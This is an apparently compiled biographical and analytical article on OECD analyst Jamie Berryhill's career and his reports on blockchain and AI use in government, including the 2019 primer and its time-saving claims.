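# Jamie Berryhill: career and writing on AI in government

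## Career and the path to writing about AI in government

Jamie Berryhill is a policy analyst at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that researches policy and sets standards for its member countries. He writes about how public bodies use AI in their own work and services, rather than how they regulate it. Before joining the OECD, he worked for the United States government. He is the first-named author of *Hello, World* (2019), an OECD primer on AI for public officials, and he later worked on generative AI and on a survey of experts about future AI risks. The OECD prepared his early papers with a working party of senior digital officials from its member countries.

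### Who speaks in an OECD report

Berryhill first worked at the OECD in the Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), a team in the Public Governance Directorate that dates from 2011. According to OPSI's *About* page, the team looks for new practices in government, studies how they become routine and advises governments that want to adopt them. Contacts in 33 member countries and seven non-member countries help guide the work and share its findings in their own countries.

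The OECD publishes such work as signed working papers and as institutional reports. The opinions in a working paper are those of its named authors and not necessarily the OECD's, so the arguments in a paper Berryhill signed can count as his and his co-authors'. An institutional report has the OECD as its author and credits its drafters only in the acknowledgements, so its arguments belong to the OECD, however much of it he drafted.

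Berryhill's name is second of four on the title page of *The uncertain promise of blockchain for government* (Lindman, Berryhill and colleagues, 2020), but he seems to have steered the paper more than he wrote it. The acknowledgements identify Juho Lindman, an information systems scholar at the University of Gothenburg, as the principal author. Mariane Piccinin Barbieri wrote much of one chapter, and Berryhill and Benjamin Welby led the work.

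### Washington

Jamie Berryhill's undated profile on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, the OECD's hub for AI policy, lists his posts in order but gives no years. Dated documents provide some of the years.

He started at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, where he worked on data-driven reviews of fraud and abuse in government programmes. One of these is very probably GAO's *Recovery Act* (2012), a report on people who owed federal tax but still received federal help to buy a home. GAO named a "Jamie L. Berryhill" among eight staff who made significant contributions to it. The name, employer and subject fit, though his OECD biographies give no middle initial. The report came from GAO's forensic audit team, which employs criminal investigators as well as auditors and analysts (GAO, 2014).

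The audit is a good example of what "data-driven" meant there. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages, and federal policy bars people with delinquent federal tax debts from that insurance. The auditors matched the tax authority's list of debtors against the FHA's list of borrowers by Social Security number. They found 6,327 borrowers who together owed $77.6 million in tax and held over $1.44 billion in insured mortgages. Some of them may have been eligible, because a valid repayment agreement lifts the bar and GAO could not systematically count such agreements from the data.

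Lenders missed the debts because confidentiality law kept tax records from them, and the credit reports they relied on often did not show the debts. Yet lenders already had some applicants sign a form releasing tax information to verify their income, and checking another box on the same form would have released the record of what they owed. GAO recommended that the housing department work out with the tax authority how lenders should collect such documents, and that it clarify its guidance on tax liens. The department agreed.

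Berryhill moved from GAO to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and oversees federal agencies. He was Chief of Policy for the United States Chief Information Officer, the official in charge of federal information technology policy. An earlier OPSI biography and the later profile use the same words to describe his work, which included restructuring how agencies govern their technology, devising new ways to fund its modernisation, and promoting transparency through open data and open source software. Neither biography links him to a particular law, memorandum or fund, so they don't justify crediting him with any of the well-known federal measures of the 2010s that fit this description.

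Berryhill had moved to Paris by 2018, when he was already signing OPSI work as an innovation policy analyst. His years at OMB therefore fall somewhere between May 2012, when the GAO audit ended, and 2018.

### Blockchain

His first technology subject at the OECD was blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Blockchain was widely discussed in 2018, and public servants kept asking OPSI what it meant for them. *Blockchains Unchained* (Berryhill, Bourgery and Hanson, 2018) explains enough for them to judge where the technology would suit their work and where it would not. Berryhill drafted the guide with Angela Hanson, a fellow analyst at OPSI, and Théo Bourgery, a former member of the team.

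The paper begins with a common office problem. Someone e-mails a document to colleagues, one of the copies is changed, and soon nobody can tell which version is correct. The usual solution is to have a trusted party keep a master copy, as a bank keeps the record of its customers' payments. But that party is then a single point of failure, and an intruder may be able to alter the record without leaving a trace.

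A blockchain gives every participant a full copy of the records and makes tampering visible. When a car is sold, for example, the seller signs the transfer with a private cryptographic key, and the other computers on the network, called nodes, check the signature with the matching public key. Valid entries wait in a queue until one node gathers a batch of them into a block. The software then computes a hash of the block, a fixed-length code that changes completely if one character of the contents changes. The codes for "OPSI" and "OPSi", for instance, look nothing alike. Each block also contains the hash of the block before it. If somebody alters an old entry, the hash of its block changes, the link to the next block breaks, and the nodes holding intact copies reject the forgery. Only a majority of nodes acting together could force a false entry through.

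Bitcoin lets anyone compete to add a block by solving a puzzle designed to use a lot of computing power, because its users have no reason to trust one another. A "permissioned" ledger admits only approved users, and under a rule called proof of authority, the operator decides which of them may add blocks. Berryhill and colleagues thought this design was more suitable for government because it avoids the puzzle's energy use and can include legal rules about who may see and write what.

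They also conceded that proof of authority is "not all that different from typical government databases". This is a significant concession because much of blockchain's appeal was that it needed no central authority, and a ledger on which a ministry decides who may write still has one. The main remaining benefit is protection against tampering, which is useful for some records but irrelevant to many others.

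The Danish Vehicle Wallet was one of eight cases and communities in the guide. A used car has a history of tests, repairs, loans, insurance and owners, and the buyer and seller each know only part of it. The seller may hide a rebuild or a theft, and the buyer may never re-register the car, so the seller keeps getting the tax bills. The Danish tax administration and a payments company therefore put the car's whole history on one distributed ledger. OPSI's *Blockchain and its Use in the Public Sector* (2018), a set of slides that accompanied the guide, presented this as a solution that reduces risk and helps Denmark collect its taxes, but OPSI called the project a proof of concept in its launch post for the guide.

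The gap between those two descriptions existed across the whole field. OPSI counted at least 202 government blockchain initiatives in 45 countries in March 2018. A year earlier, Deloitte and Tufts University had counted 117 in 26 countries, but the two lists are a poor measure of growth because different groups compiled them. The most common label in the 2018 list was strategy or research, given to 42 initiatives.

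Berryhill and his co-authors warned officials against some uses. A ledger that nobody can edit is poorly suited to records that need regular correction or deletion, and blockchains handle small entries well but large files poorly. Somebody must still write the code and govern the system, so a government needs its own technical knowledge even if it hires contractors. But the executive summary ended by stating that policy-makers must understand the technology because "this trend is already deeply transformative", a claim that the follow-up did not support.

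### Why so little came of it

In late 2019 OPSI began asking why blockchain had not made a bigger difference. Berryhill advertised for a consultant to write a paper, with author credit, on "the uncertain promise of blockchain for government", so the title and the doubt it expressed preceded the research. Lindman and colleagues wrote the resulting paper. Its foreword states that "blockchain projects have had minimal impact on the public sector so far." Hundreds of pilots had produced few successes, and blockchain-based public services with actual users were rare.

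Publicity was part of the explanation. Launches get more coverage than cancellations, so a reader of the trade press in those years could believe a revolution was under way, even as many projects missed their goals, ran out of funding and faded from view. One entrepreneur told the researchers that his start-up had been entirely unprepared for the press attention its first pilot received. The paper also cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which only 7% of respondents had deployed blockchain or planned to within a year, and describes even that figure as optimistic.

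In 2018 Berryhill and his co-authors had written that the "real disruptive nature" of blockchain lay in automated systems that might relieve banks and governments of their role as trusted third parties. The 2020 paper disputes this. It argues that people who trust a public authority do so partly because of elections, the rule of law and the right to due process, none of which a tamper-proof ledger supplies. Some official business, such as a change in the ownership of a property, resembles a payment because it is a single event that a ledger can record. Other decisions take judgement, such as whether someone is really looking for work or which of several claims to a house is valid. The paper also found that public bodies' actual uses of blockchain had little to do with replacing the state.

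The paper offers officials a three-step test for a project. A blockchain solution is viable if it can be made to work, valuable if it brings a clear benefit, and vital only if the service could not exist without it. The organisers of many early projects started with the first step, wanting to learn how to implement the technology. The best example of the third step is in Estonia, where the information systems authority stores time-stamped hashes of important records, such as those in the health and succession registries, so that anyone can check whether a record has changed. The authors judged the method vital for that purpose, but found that an ordinary database worked better for other needs of the same services. The Estonian technology predates the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, and some enthusiasts deny that it counts as a blockchain.

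The authors found that projects did better when they had a clear purpose, chose blockchain because it suited the task, and paid attention to users. Projects did worse when they aimed to disrupt a whole service, had limited scalability, or faced legal uncertainty. The authors acknowledge that the evidence is thin. It consists of a handful of cases, often anecdotal, with no long list of clear successes and failures to compare. This is enough to support the finding that little had happened, but it supports the explanations less well.

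### Innovation trends and work across borders

Alongside the technology papers, Berryhill worked on a broader series, *Embracing Innovation in Government*, an annual report on global trends. OPSI and the Mohammed Bin Rashid Centre for Government Innovation, a United Arab Emirates body, ran a worldwide call for examples of public sector innovation and drew on the entries for the report. By 2018 the call had brought in more than 400 initiatives. OECD Secretary-General Angel Gurría launched the third edition (2019) at the World Government Summit in Dubai, and Berryhill announced it on OPSI's blog.

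Berryhill and colleagues said that their blockchain guide built on research from the series, which had featured the technology in every edition up to 2018. The 2017 report described a digital plebiscite on Colombia's peace treaty, and the 2018 report described an effort to give digital identities to people without official papers.

In 2021 the partners turned from trends in what governments already do to innovation across national and other jurisdictional borders, which OPSI thought governments ought to do more of together. The COVID-19 crisis was part of the background. OPSI's *Blogs by Jamie Berryhill* page records a new call for cases, workshops, and a planned series of three reports. The first dealt with how governments can jointly govern problems that cross borders. A later one, which OPSI launched in November 2021, covered experimentation and collective intelligence, the pooling of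 knowledge from many people. By then Berryhill's title was Innovation Lead. His role is clearer here than in the trends reports because the OECD.AI profile says that he led OPSI's portfolio on cross-border innovation, though this does not mean he wrote every report in it.

### From blockchain to AI

OPSI had planned *Blockchains Unchained* as the first of a series of plain overviews for public servants. In 2019 it put a draft primer on AI out for public consultation, which closed on 15 September, and Berryhill announced the final version after ten months of research. OPSI also worked with the OECD's digital government unit on projects that included AI in the public sector. The blockchain guide probably served as a model for *Hello, World*, since both aimed to explain a fashionable technology to officials who had to make decisions about it. Berryhill has not published an account of why he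 moved from one subject to the other.

Berryhill's work on AI also influenced the work on blockchain. The consultancy Deloitte devised a three-step test for "cognitive technologies" such as AI. Berryhill and his co-authors used it in the AI primer, and Lindman and colleagues then adapted it to blockchain in their 2020 paper. That paper's list of ten myths includes the belief that blockchain is a generic technological solution, like AI. So by 2020 his team was already treating AI as more widely applicable than blockchain, whose use had to be justified case by case.

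### His present post

Berryhill began working for the OECD.AI Policy Observatory between late 2021 and January 2024. In a post there dated 23 January 2024, he asked readers how to improve its database of national AI policies. His OECD.AI profile lists that database, generative AI and AI foresight as his projects, and OPSI as a former role. Copies of OPSI's *About* page from May and November 2024 don't list him among the staff.

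Later sources link him to public governance again. A post under his name on OPSI's site invites graduate students to "join our team", the OECD's Innovative, Digital and Open Government Division, as interns in autumn 2025. A 2025 OECD report on AI in government also connects him to public governance. He may have moved back after 2024, or he may have worked in both areas at once. A return is the simpler explanation, but no dated announcement confirms either. His OECD.AI profile and OECD's *Jamie Berryhill*, a speaker page on its events site, both give his title as "Policy Analyst".

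## The 2019 primer on AI in the public sector

*Hello, World* (Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues, 2019) is a 184-page primer meant to teach public officials enough about AI to judge where it would help them. People learning to code traditionally start with a program that displays the words "Hello, World!", and the authors intended the primer as a similar first step. They included some technical detail because officials who understand the tools can choose between them and negotiate better with the companies that sell them.

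Kévin Kok Heang was Berryhill's colleague at OPSI. Rob Clogher was studying for an executive master's degree in public administration at New York University and University College London, and Keegan McBride managed GovAiLab at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. The acknowledgements credit all four with the drafting but don't list who wrote each chapter, so the arguments can't be attributed to any one of them. Two OPSI colleagues, Piret Tõnurist and Alex Roberts, contributed significantly to the part on preparing for future change.

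Over ten months, the team read national strategies and existing studies, interviewed and corresponded with officials in countries such as Canada, Finland and Japan, and collected cases, some of them from an OPSI website where public bodies describe their own innovations. The team had little scholarship to draw on. A literature review cited in the primer covered nearly 1,700 studies of AI, of which only 59 dealt with the public sector. According to *Report Launch*, a post by Berryhill, Kok Heang and colleagues, the public consultation on the draft brought about 1,500 comments from over 75 people and organisations, and the team made many changes in response. The final text includes one contributor's remark that "speed can masquerade as intelligence, but isn't", an objection to loose use of the word "intelligence".

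### The technology, as explained to officials

The authors adopted the OECD's definition of AI rather than trying to settle the question themselves. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine that, for objectives defined by humans, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". They also warned that the everyday meaning of AI shifts, because people tend to stop using the term for things computers can do reliably, such as beating people at chess or finding the quickest route across a city.

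For an official choosing a system, the more useful distinction is between rules-based AI and machine learning. In a rules-based system, people write the instructions as IF-THEN statements. A rules-based chess program contains the rules of the game and rules for picking a good move. A machine-learning chess program instead finds patterns in the moves and results of many past games.

Rules are easy to read, so an official can explain why the system produced a given result. But somebody has to foresee every exception, and as the list grows, new rules begin to contradict old ones. Machine learning handles complicated problems better, but it needs good data, and people often can't explain the results of its most powerful form, deep learning.

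One example in the primer is a model that predicts whether residents will drive or take public transport. Developers gather records of the weather and of what people chose each day. They usually train the model on about 80% of the records and hold back the other 20% to test its predictions. If the predictions are accurate enough, the city can use the model with the weather forecast to decide how much transport to provide. Most of the work is collecting and preparing the data. The authors cite a survey in which data scientists spent up to 60% of their time cleaning and preparing data, 20% collecting it and 20% analysing it.

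One part of the explanation is now out of date. The 2019 primer described all existing AI as "narrow", meaning that each system could do only specific tasks. A few years later, government offices began using chatbots that can draft, summarise and translate without separate training for each task.

### Government's roles and the count of strategies

The primer lists six roles a government can play in AI: funding it, buying it or developing it with partners, regulating it, bringing people together to agree on standards, looking after public data that AI systems need, and using AI in its own services. One government often plays several of these roles at once, which can be awkward, for example when a ministry is eager to use a new system and the same government must decide how tightly to regulate it. The primer is mainly about governments' use of AI in their own services, though it also covers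 the national strategies in which they set their priorities.

By 15 November 2019, OPSI had identified 50 countries, counting the European Union as one, that had or were developing a national AI strategy. Of these, 36 had or planned a separate public sector strategy or a dedicated part of a broader one. Four others discussed government mainly as a support for the wider economy, and OPSI could not classify several unfinished strategies.

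OPSI arrived at the count of 36 by reading the countries' strategies itself and, where a strategy had yet to appear, relying on public statements about what it would contain. The count therefore measures intentions, and a country could be on the list without using any AI. *OECD urges the global sector to start taking AI much more seriously* (Flood, 2019), a favourable news report on the primer, wrongly described the 36 as governments that the OECD had polled.

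The authors reported that the EU had called for public and private investment of at least EUR 20 million by the end of 2020. This is almost certainly a slip for EUR 20 billion, because they then reported that the EU had itself allocated EUR 1.5 billion for research.

### Three cases

Public bodies that invite residents to submit ideas online can receive more text than their staff can read. CitizenLab, a Belgian company, built a platform that uses natural language processing, the branch of AI that handles human language, to sort contributions by topic and group similar ones together. Officials can then break the groups down by location or type of resident, and may find, for example, that one neighbourhood wants better roads while the next wants more traffic stops.

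In early 2019, as young Belgians protested about climate change, CitizenLab opened a site for their proposals. Over three months, users submitted 1,700 ideas and 2,600 comments and cast 32,000 votes. They wrote in French, Dutch and English, and the company got the best results by automatically translating everything into one language before analysing it. It was using the findings to prepare a report for elected officials with 16 recommendations. Local governments that used the platform for their own consultations said it saved time and helped them understand residents' needs. The town of Temse, for instance, mapped residents' ideas about transport, which helped it decide where to spend money. But the case study gives no figures for the time saved and reports no test of whether a person would have grouped the same contributions the same way.

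Canada's transport department had a similar problem with air cargo. It receives nearly a million records a year before the cargo is loaded, and an employee reading one a minute would read less than a tenth of them. In 2018 a team tried two kinds of machine learning on past records. It used supervised learning, which relies on examples with known answers, to look for features of shipments that staff had judged risky. It also looked for unusual shipments using unsupervised learning, which works without known answers. The team also tested software that used the free-text fields to label each record by risk.

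The team reported that the software could generate accurate risk indicators, and that AI could increase safety and security 15-fold because it could check every record instead of a small subset. The 15-fold figure measures the increase in records checked, which doesn't make flights 15 times safer. A model that learns from past human judgements can also learn their mistakes. When the department described the project to OPSI, it had not yet compared the new method with the old one, and it expected a finished system in March 2021 at the earliest.

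Every year, staff at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics read hundreds of thousands of survey responses about workplace injuries and illnesses and gave each one a set of codes, which took 25,000 hours. In 2014 the bureau began using AI on the easiest responses, and by the time of the primer, AI was coding half of all responses. The bureau said the system could code as much in a day as a trained employee could in a month, and more accurately. Managers told staff that the aim was to free them for harder cases, and offered training in machine learning. Of the three examples, this one has the best evidence because the system was in regular use and the bureau had compared it with human work, though the figures are the bureau's own.

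### Choosing the problem before the tool

In the primer's final chapter, Berryhill and his co-authors worried that organisations often choose a new technology first and then look for a use for it. They therefore advised officials to start with the needs of citizens and government, and the obstacles to meeting them. The British start-up Accurx, for example, set out to improve antibiotic prescriptions with machine learning, but found a more effective business in text messages that got more patients to attend their appointments.

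Once officials know the problem, they can break the service into tasks and ask whether AI would do any of them better. The authors expected AI to predict better than people where many factors interact, where there is plenty of stable and representative data, and where the same kind of prediction comes up often. They considered it a poor choice for rare events or circumstances that keep changing. For the next step, they pointed to the government of New South Wales in Australia, which asks whether an AI solution is viable, valuable and vital, based on Deloitte's test. The authors thought that AI might not be the best answer to "many or even most problems".

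If AI passes that test, the government still needs skilled staff and data that it may lawfully use and that represents the people affected before it can rely on the technology. Even a government that hires a contractor needs managers who can write a sensible contract and tell whether the product works. The primer recommended teams that combine technical knowledge with law, policy and experience of the service, and advised against long contracts that tie a government to one supplier's technology.

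Trust was the hardest requirement. The authors described a risk-assessment tool in Broward County, Florida, that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. It often overstated the risk for black defendants and understated it for white ones. Outsiders could not always inspect such software because companies owned the code. The authors thought a government should be able to explain any automated decision that affects someone's life and let that person challenge it. Having an official approve each decision helps, but they warned that this raises costs and doesn't remove the problem, since the official also needs to know why the system made its recommendation.

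The last requirement, room to experiment, conflicts somewhat with the others. The authors admitted that experiments can undermine consistent procedures, but they feared that a government waiting for perfect rules would hardly use AI at all. They suggested "sandboxes", controlled settings where a team can try a system for a limited time, sometimes under relaxed rules. They also pointed out that human decisions are neither fully accurate nor free of bias, so delay also has drawbacks.

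This is a reasonable answer for small trials. It fits less well with the primer's more urgent passages, which say there is "little room for spectators" and no time to wait and see. An official under that pressure could easily start with the technology, which is the mistake the primer tries to prevent.

### The advice applied to one service

Latvia's Register of Enterprises, where companies file their registration documents, is a good example to test the method on. In June 2018 it launched UNA, a chatbot that answers common questions in writing and tells people the status of their applications. The primer describes UNA only briefly, so most of the reasoning below applies the primer's advice rather than reporting what Latvia did.

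Business owners have routine questions at all hours and, without online help, would have to visit or telephone. Even without AI, a clear web page might answer many of these questions, and a chatbot with fixed rules could answer more. Machine learning becomes worth the trouble if people phrase the same question in too many ways for anyone to write rules covering them all.

The register would then need a collection of real questions with correct answers, a secure link to its records of applications, and people to maintain the system. Latvia developed UNA with a private company, and the register's employees keep teaching it new questions and answers. The risk is fairly low because UNA gives information and doesn't decide whether to register a company, but a wrong answer could still waste somebody's time or money. Portugal's similar chatbot, Sigma, offers to connect users to a person when it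 detects that its answer is inadequate, which would be a sensible safeguard here too.

A trial could begin with a few topics and track how many answers were right and whether staff received fewer calls. The primer reports neither result for UNA. It says that UNA gave over 22,000 answers to almost 4,000 users, and that Latvia was already working on an assistant for its whole public sector.

### Could AI free a third of public servants' time?

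Berryhill and colleagues made the primer's boldest claim in its abstract, writing that in just a few years AI was expected to have the potential to "free up nearly one-third of public servants' time". The OECD's summary page, *Hello, World! Artificial Intelligence and its Use in the Public Sector*, reuses most of the abstract but omits this sentence.

The authors took the estimate from a 2017 work by Peter Viechnicki and William Eggers of Deloitte, very probably *How much time and money can AI save government?*. Deloitte had a commercial interest in the subject, and the report begins by describing the AI services it sold to federal agencies.

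Deloitte studied the US federal government, whose employees work about 4.3 billion hours a year, according to FedTech's *7 Ways AI Could Save the Government Money and Boost Productivity* (2017). A companion report, Deloitte's *AI-augmented government*, estimates that with low investment, AI would speed up tasks by 20% and free 96.7 million hours a year, about 2% of all hours worked. With high investment, it would speed up tasks by 200% and free 1.2 billion hours, about 28%. Flood (2017) reported the higher figure as a saving of 30%, which Deloitte expected within five to seven years of a government adopting AI.

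"Nearly one-third" therefore rounds up the top of a very wide range. Berryhill and his co-authors also dropped the condition about investment and applied an American estimate to public servants in general. Elsewhere in the primer, they cited the same work for a different claim, that the average civil servant spends up to 30% of the time on paperwork and other basic administrative tasks. If these tasks take up no more than 30% of working time, AI could free that much only by eliminating all of them or by also saving time on other work.

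The forecast also assumes that AI can do the tasks, that this saves staff time, and that they spend that time on better work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics example is good evidence for the first assumption, but on a small scale. The bureau's coding took 25,000 hours a year, so even automating all of it would have saved a tiny fraction of the federal total.

Trials of AI assistants are a better test of the second. For someone who works 37 hours a week, Deloitte's range comes to between 10 minutes and just over two hours a day. In 2025 the UK's Government Digital Service published the results of a three-month trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Participants estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of the working day. The same year, Pennsylvania's state government reported that employees in a smaller pilot of ChatGPT saved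 95 minutes a day, or about 21% of the same working day, but that figure covers only the days they used the tool.

Employees reported both figures themselves, and a person who drafts a letter faster may lose some of the saved time checking it. The UK's Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot pilot and found that staff saved time on some tasks, but it found no robust evidence that productivity had improved.

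Six years after the primer came out, the largest of these trials had found about a fifth of the saving that the primer's abstract led officials to expect. These results don't strictly refute the forecast, which was about potential, and Deloitte's top figure assumed heavy investment rather than a few months with an office assistant.

The third assumption is about management. Berryhill and his co-authors hoped that staff would move from routine tasks to complex cases and dealing with citizens, and they thought AI unlikely to replace public sector workers in the short term. Deloitte, however, expected AI to eliminate some government jobs as well as create new ones, FedTech reported. In their discussion of skills, Berryhill and his co-authors acknowledged that the outcome would depend on senior leaders, who could use the time AI saved to improve services or to cut posts.

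## Later OECD reports on AI in government

The OECD published several more works on AI in government after the 2019 primer, mostly institutional reports. Berryhill drafted much of two of them, shared the drafting of a third with eleven colleagues, and reviewed a fourth. It is not known whether he worked on a fifth.

### Who wrote what

*The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022) covers Latin America and the Caribbean. The OECD produced it with CAF, the region's development bank. Berryhill drafted it with Ricardo Zapata, then a digital government consultant, and four colleagues contributed. Officials from the region gave interviews, and Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Paraguay and Uruguay organised fact-finding missions.

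In the introduction, the OECD reused the primer's list of the roles a government can play in AI. It also counted AI strategies in the region, which, like the primer's count, measures governments' intentions. Seven countries had or were developing a national AI strategy, and most of these strategies recognised the importance of AI in the public sector.

Zapata wrote the OECD paper *Governing with Artificial Intelligence: Are governments ready?* (2024) with Barbara-Chiara Ubaldi, who had overseen the Latin American report. They analysed 71 uses of AI in 31 member countries, according to *OECD urges countries to gear up for ‘governing with AI’* (2024), an article in the civil service trade publication Global Government Forum. The acknowledgements name two people "among others" from the directorate that runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, where Berryhill was working by then. He may have commented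 on a draft, but this can't be established.

Berryhill reviewed the OECD's 2025 report on AI in social security, according to its acknowledgements. Mario Restuccia, Julian Olsen and Magdalena Burtscher wrote the chapters.

The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* of September 2025 shares its main title with the 2024 paper but is much longer. Berryhill, Ubaldi and Zapata managed the project. According to the OECD's acknowledgements, Berryhill and Zapata drafted the first three chapters, which cover benefits and risks, current uses, and obstacles. Berryhill was also one of 17 people who drafted the fourth, on policy. Specialists, not Berryhill, wrote the fifth, which covers 11 functions of government, including tax administration and the courts. Delegates from member governments reviewed the report, which presents the OECD's positions.

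### Two hundred uses of AI

The OECD's 2025 report draws on 200 examples of AI in government. Its second chapter, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, explains that the team found them by searching published material, talking to officials in OECD working parties and networks, and using collections that OPSI and the OECD.AI Policy Observatory already kept, including entries from a 2024 open call for innovations. The examples are not a random sample, and the OECD acknowledged that the findings don't generalise to all government AI.

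Public services, civic participation and justice had the most examples of AI use, while policy evaluation, tax administration and civil service reform had few. Public services cover many kinds of organisation, which partly explains their lead. AI is relatively easy to use in civic participation because the data is usually already public. Courts have long backlogs and too few staff, which gives them a strong reason to try AI even though mistakes there can be serious. The public prosecution service in Buenos Aires, for example, has used Prometea to automate repetitive legal work since 2017, and in 2024 began exploring ChatGPT for analysing cases and drafting decisions. The OECD reported that drafting time fell from an hour to 10 minutes.

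The low count for tax may partly reflect under-reporting. Tax authorities have used rules-based systems for years, and officials told the OECD that governments may no longer think to report such familiar tools as AI. Two larger databases, with nearly 1,500 uses in the European Union and about 700 in Latin America and the Caribbean, have a broadly similar distribution. This gives some support to the OECD's counts, but the databases probably also favour projects that governments like to publicise.

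The OECD found that the most common aim, in 57% of the cases, was to automate, streamline or tailor processes and services. More of these cases involved helping staff with analysis (31% of all cases) than automating routine tasks (9%). This is surprising because the primer had emphasised AI's potential to relieve officials of routine work. The OECD suggested that governments might be moving towards more complex uses or neglecting simple ones. Another possible explanation is that few officials submit routine tools to a collection of innovations.

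The executive summary gives a smaller estimate of the possible savings than the primer's estimate of a third of public servants' time. Citing the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, the OECD wrote that AI could automate 84% of repetitive public service transactions in the UK and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. For comparison, 20,000 civil servants took part in the Copilot trial alone.

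Generative AI, which the primer had not anticipated, was still rare in these collections. It accounted for 61 of 1,343 uses (4.5%) in a European Commission database that the OECD cited. Many of the examples were experimental, and some of the most advanced were chatbots. The OECD thought governments were missing some of the technology's potential to summarise large amounts of material and personalise services. But it advised them not to abandon older kinds of AI for the latest tool when that tool didn't suit the problem.

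### The framework applied to a French assistant

The fourth chapter, the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, groups its advice under three headings. Enablers are the conditions a government needs to adopt AI: governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships. Guardrails are laws, guidance, transparency requirements, risk management and oversight. Engagement means involving the public, civil servants and other countries. The OECD suggests that governments build these up gradually, according to their circumstances.

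France's Albert is a generative AI assistant for public employees who answer questions from the public. It searches the regulations, summarises what it finds and drafts a reply, which the employee checks.

Several of the enablers were in place. The government's digital directorate runs an AI incubator, launched in July 2023, that selects projects for their likely impact, usefulness to other public bodies, involvement of users and compliance with ethical standards. Albert uses open-source models, so the state doesn't have to pay to train one from scratch and is less dependent on a single supplier. Other public bodies can build on the same models through a shared software interface. In 2023, the French data protection authority chose Albert as one of four projects for a "sandbox" that offered expert help with privacy law but no exemption from it.

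The remaining enablers are advice rather than a record of what France did. Staff would need training in what the assistant gets wrong. The government should estimate the benefits and risks before spending much money, and track costs afterwards. Its contracts for any outside services should protect its data and let it change suppliers. Universities or companies could supply skills it lacks.

A language model can invent a rule or describe a service that doesn't exist, and the main safeguard is the employee's check. But the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, the report's first chapter, gives reasons to doubt that such checks always work. People tend to trust a computer's answer because it seems neutral, which is called automation bias. Officials also have an incentive to agree with the system, since someone who overrules it and is wrong looks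 doubly responsible. Some governments have made staff justify in writing any decision against a system's advice. A sensible precaution for Albert would be to plant some wrong answers during a trial and count how many the employees catch.

Engagement was part of the incubator's method, which relies on quick feedback from users. Albert's direct users are civil servants, but the people who receive the answers are also affected. A government following the framework would tell those people that AI had helped with the reply, ask whether it solved their problem, and give them a way to complain if it didn't.

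### What became of the primer's advice

The 2025 report cites *Hello, World* in several places, including on teams that combine different specialists and on contracts that keep data in public hands. The two most important citations concern leadership and choosing which problem to address. Berryhill helped draft the chapter that contains both, so they show continuity in his work but not that the primer influenced other people.

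The OECD repeated the primer's view that senior leaders must set the tone and explain the benefits of AI. Its main example was the UK, where Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer both promoted AI as prime minister. This example shows political enthusiasm, but not whether services improved. A European Commission survey of 576 public managers in seven countries is more informative. It found that leaders could influence adoption especially through incentives and money, and that managers were generally dissatisfied with how much they had of both.

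The advice to start from the problem had gained support since 2019. The OECD repeated it, now citing research by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that misunderstanding the problem and using AI unnecessarily were two main causes of failed AI projects. Some governments had also added similar advice to their own guidance. The UK's *AI Playbook*, for instance, tells public servants to be open to the conclusion that AI is not the best solution. The primer may have influenced this guidance, but the idea was common enough that governments could have got it elsewhere.

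### How quickly should governments move?

The primer had urged officials to choose problems carefully and not to wait. In 2025 the OECD made the point about waiting more formally by listing inaction as a risk, alongside ethical risks, operational failures, the exclusion of people without digital access or skills, and public resistance.

The OECD argued that a government that delays adopting AI misses out on better services and falls behind the private sector, and may then lack the knowledge to use or regulate AI. Fear of making a mistake can lead to "analysis paralysis" that stops even harmless projects. The OECD warned that governments that don't soon build their own capacity "may struggle to ever catch up".

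The evidence for the risk of inaction is weaker than for the other four risks. The OECD could assess each of the 200 cases for those four, and judged that 93% had potential operational risks, 56% ethical risks, 50% risks of public resistance and 38% risks of exclusion. These figures don't measure how often the problems occurred. But the OECD conceded that the cost of inaction may be impossible to measure precisely. The cost can still be real, but it is hard to weigh against a known harm.

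Two of the worst harms came from systems meant to recover public money. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched records and averaged people's incomes to calculate supposed overpayments. It sent 470,000 incorrect debt notices without human verification, and its calculations proved unlawful. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm wrongly accused 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. It targeted families with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds, and many had to repay money they didn't owe. The OECD noted that many people would not count Robodebt as AI, but the scheme is still a relevant warning because a quarter of the 200 cases involved detecting improper transactions or integrity risks.

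Such systems can leave more room for human judgement. Brazil's Alice, for example, checks public purchasing for signs of fraud and error. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits. A false alarm from Alice leads to an unnecessary audit, rather than straight to a demand for money as it did under Robodebt.

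On the pace of adoption, the OECD advised governments to start with uses that have high benefits and low risks. Global Government Forum led its coverage with this advice in *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025). The advice is sensible but difficult to follow. The OECD admitted that most governments lacked the measurements of savings, service quality and harm needed to identify such uses. A government may also classify a system as low-risk to avoid stricter requirements. The OECD acknowledged this incentive in a note, citing the Netherlands Court of Audit, which had found in 2024 that the Dutch central government often didn't assess the risks of its AI.

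In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised a more basic objection to rapid adoption. It found "a surprising lack of evidence" about how well AI tools work, even in technical terms, and called for governments to compare them in context with existing methods. The OECD quoted this general criticism of public sector AI in its report. It agreed that better measurement should be a priority but maintained that governments could not wait for every uncertainty to be resolved.

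Both positions are compatible with small trials with a clear measure of success. They differ more over what to do when a trial has no such measure. The OECD's own account of pilots supports the institute's position on this point. The OECD (2025) stressed in its press release that many projects were stuck in the pilot phase, and a government that hasn't measured a pilot's results has little basis for expanding or ending it.

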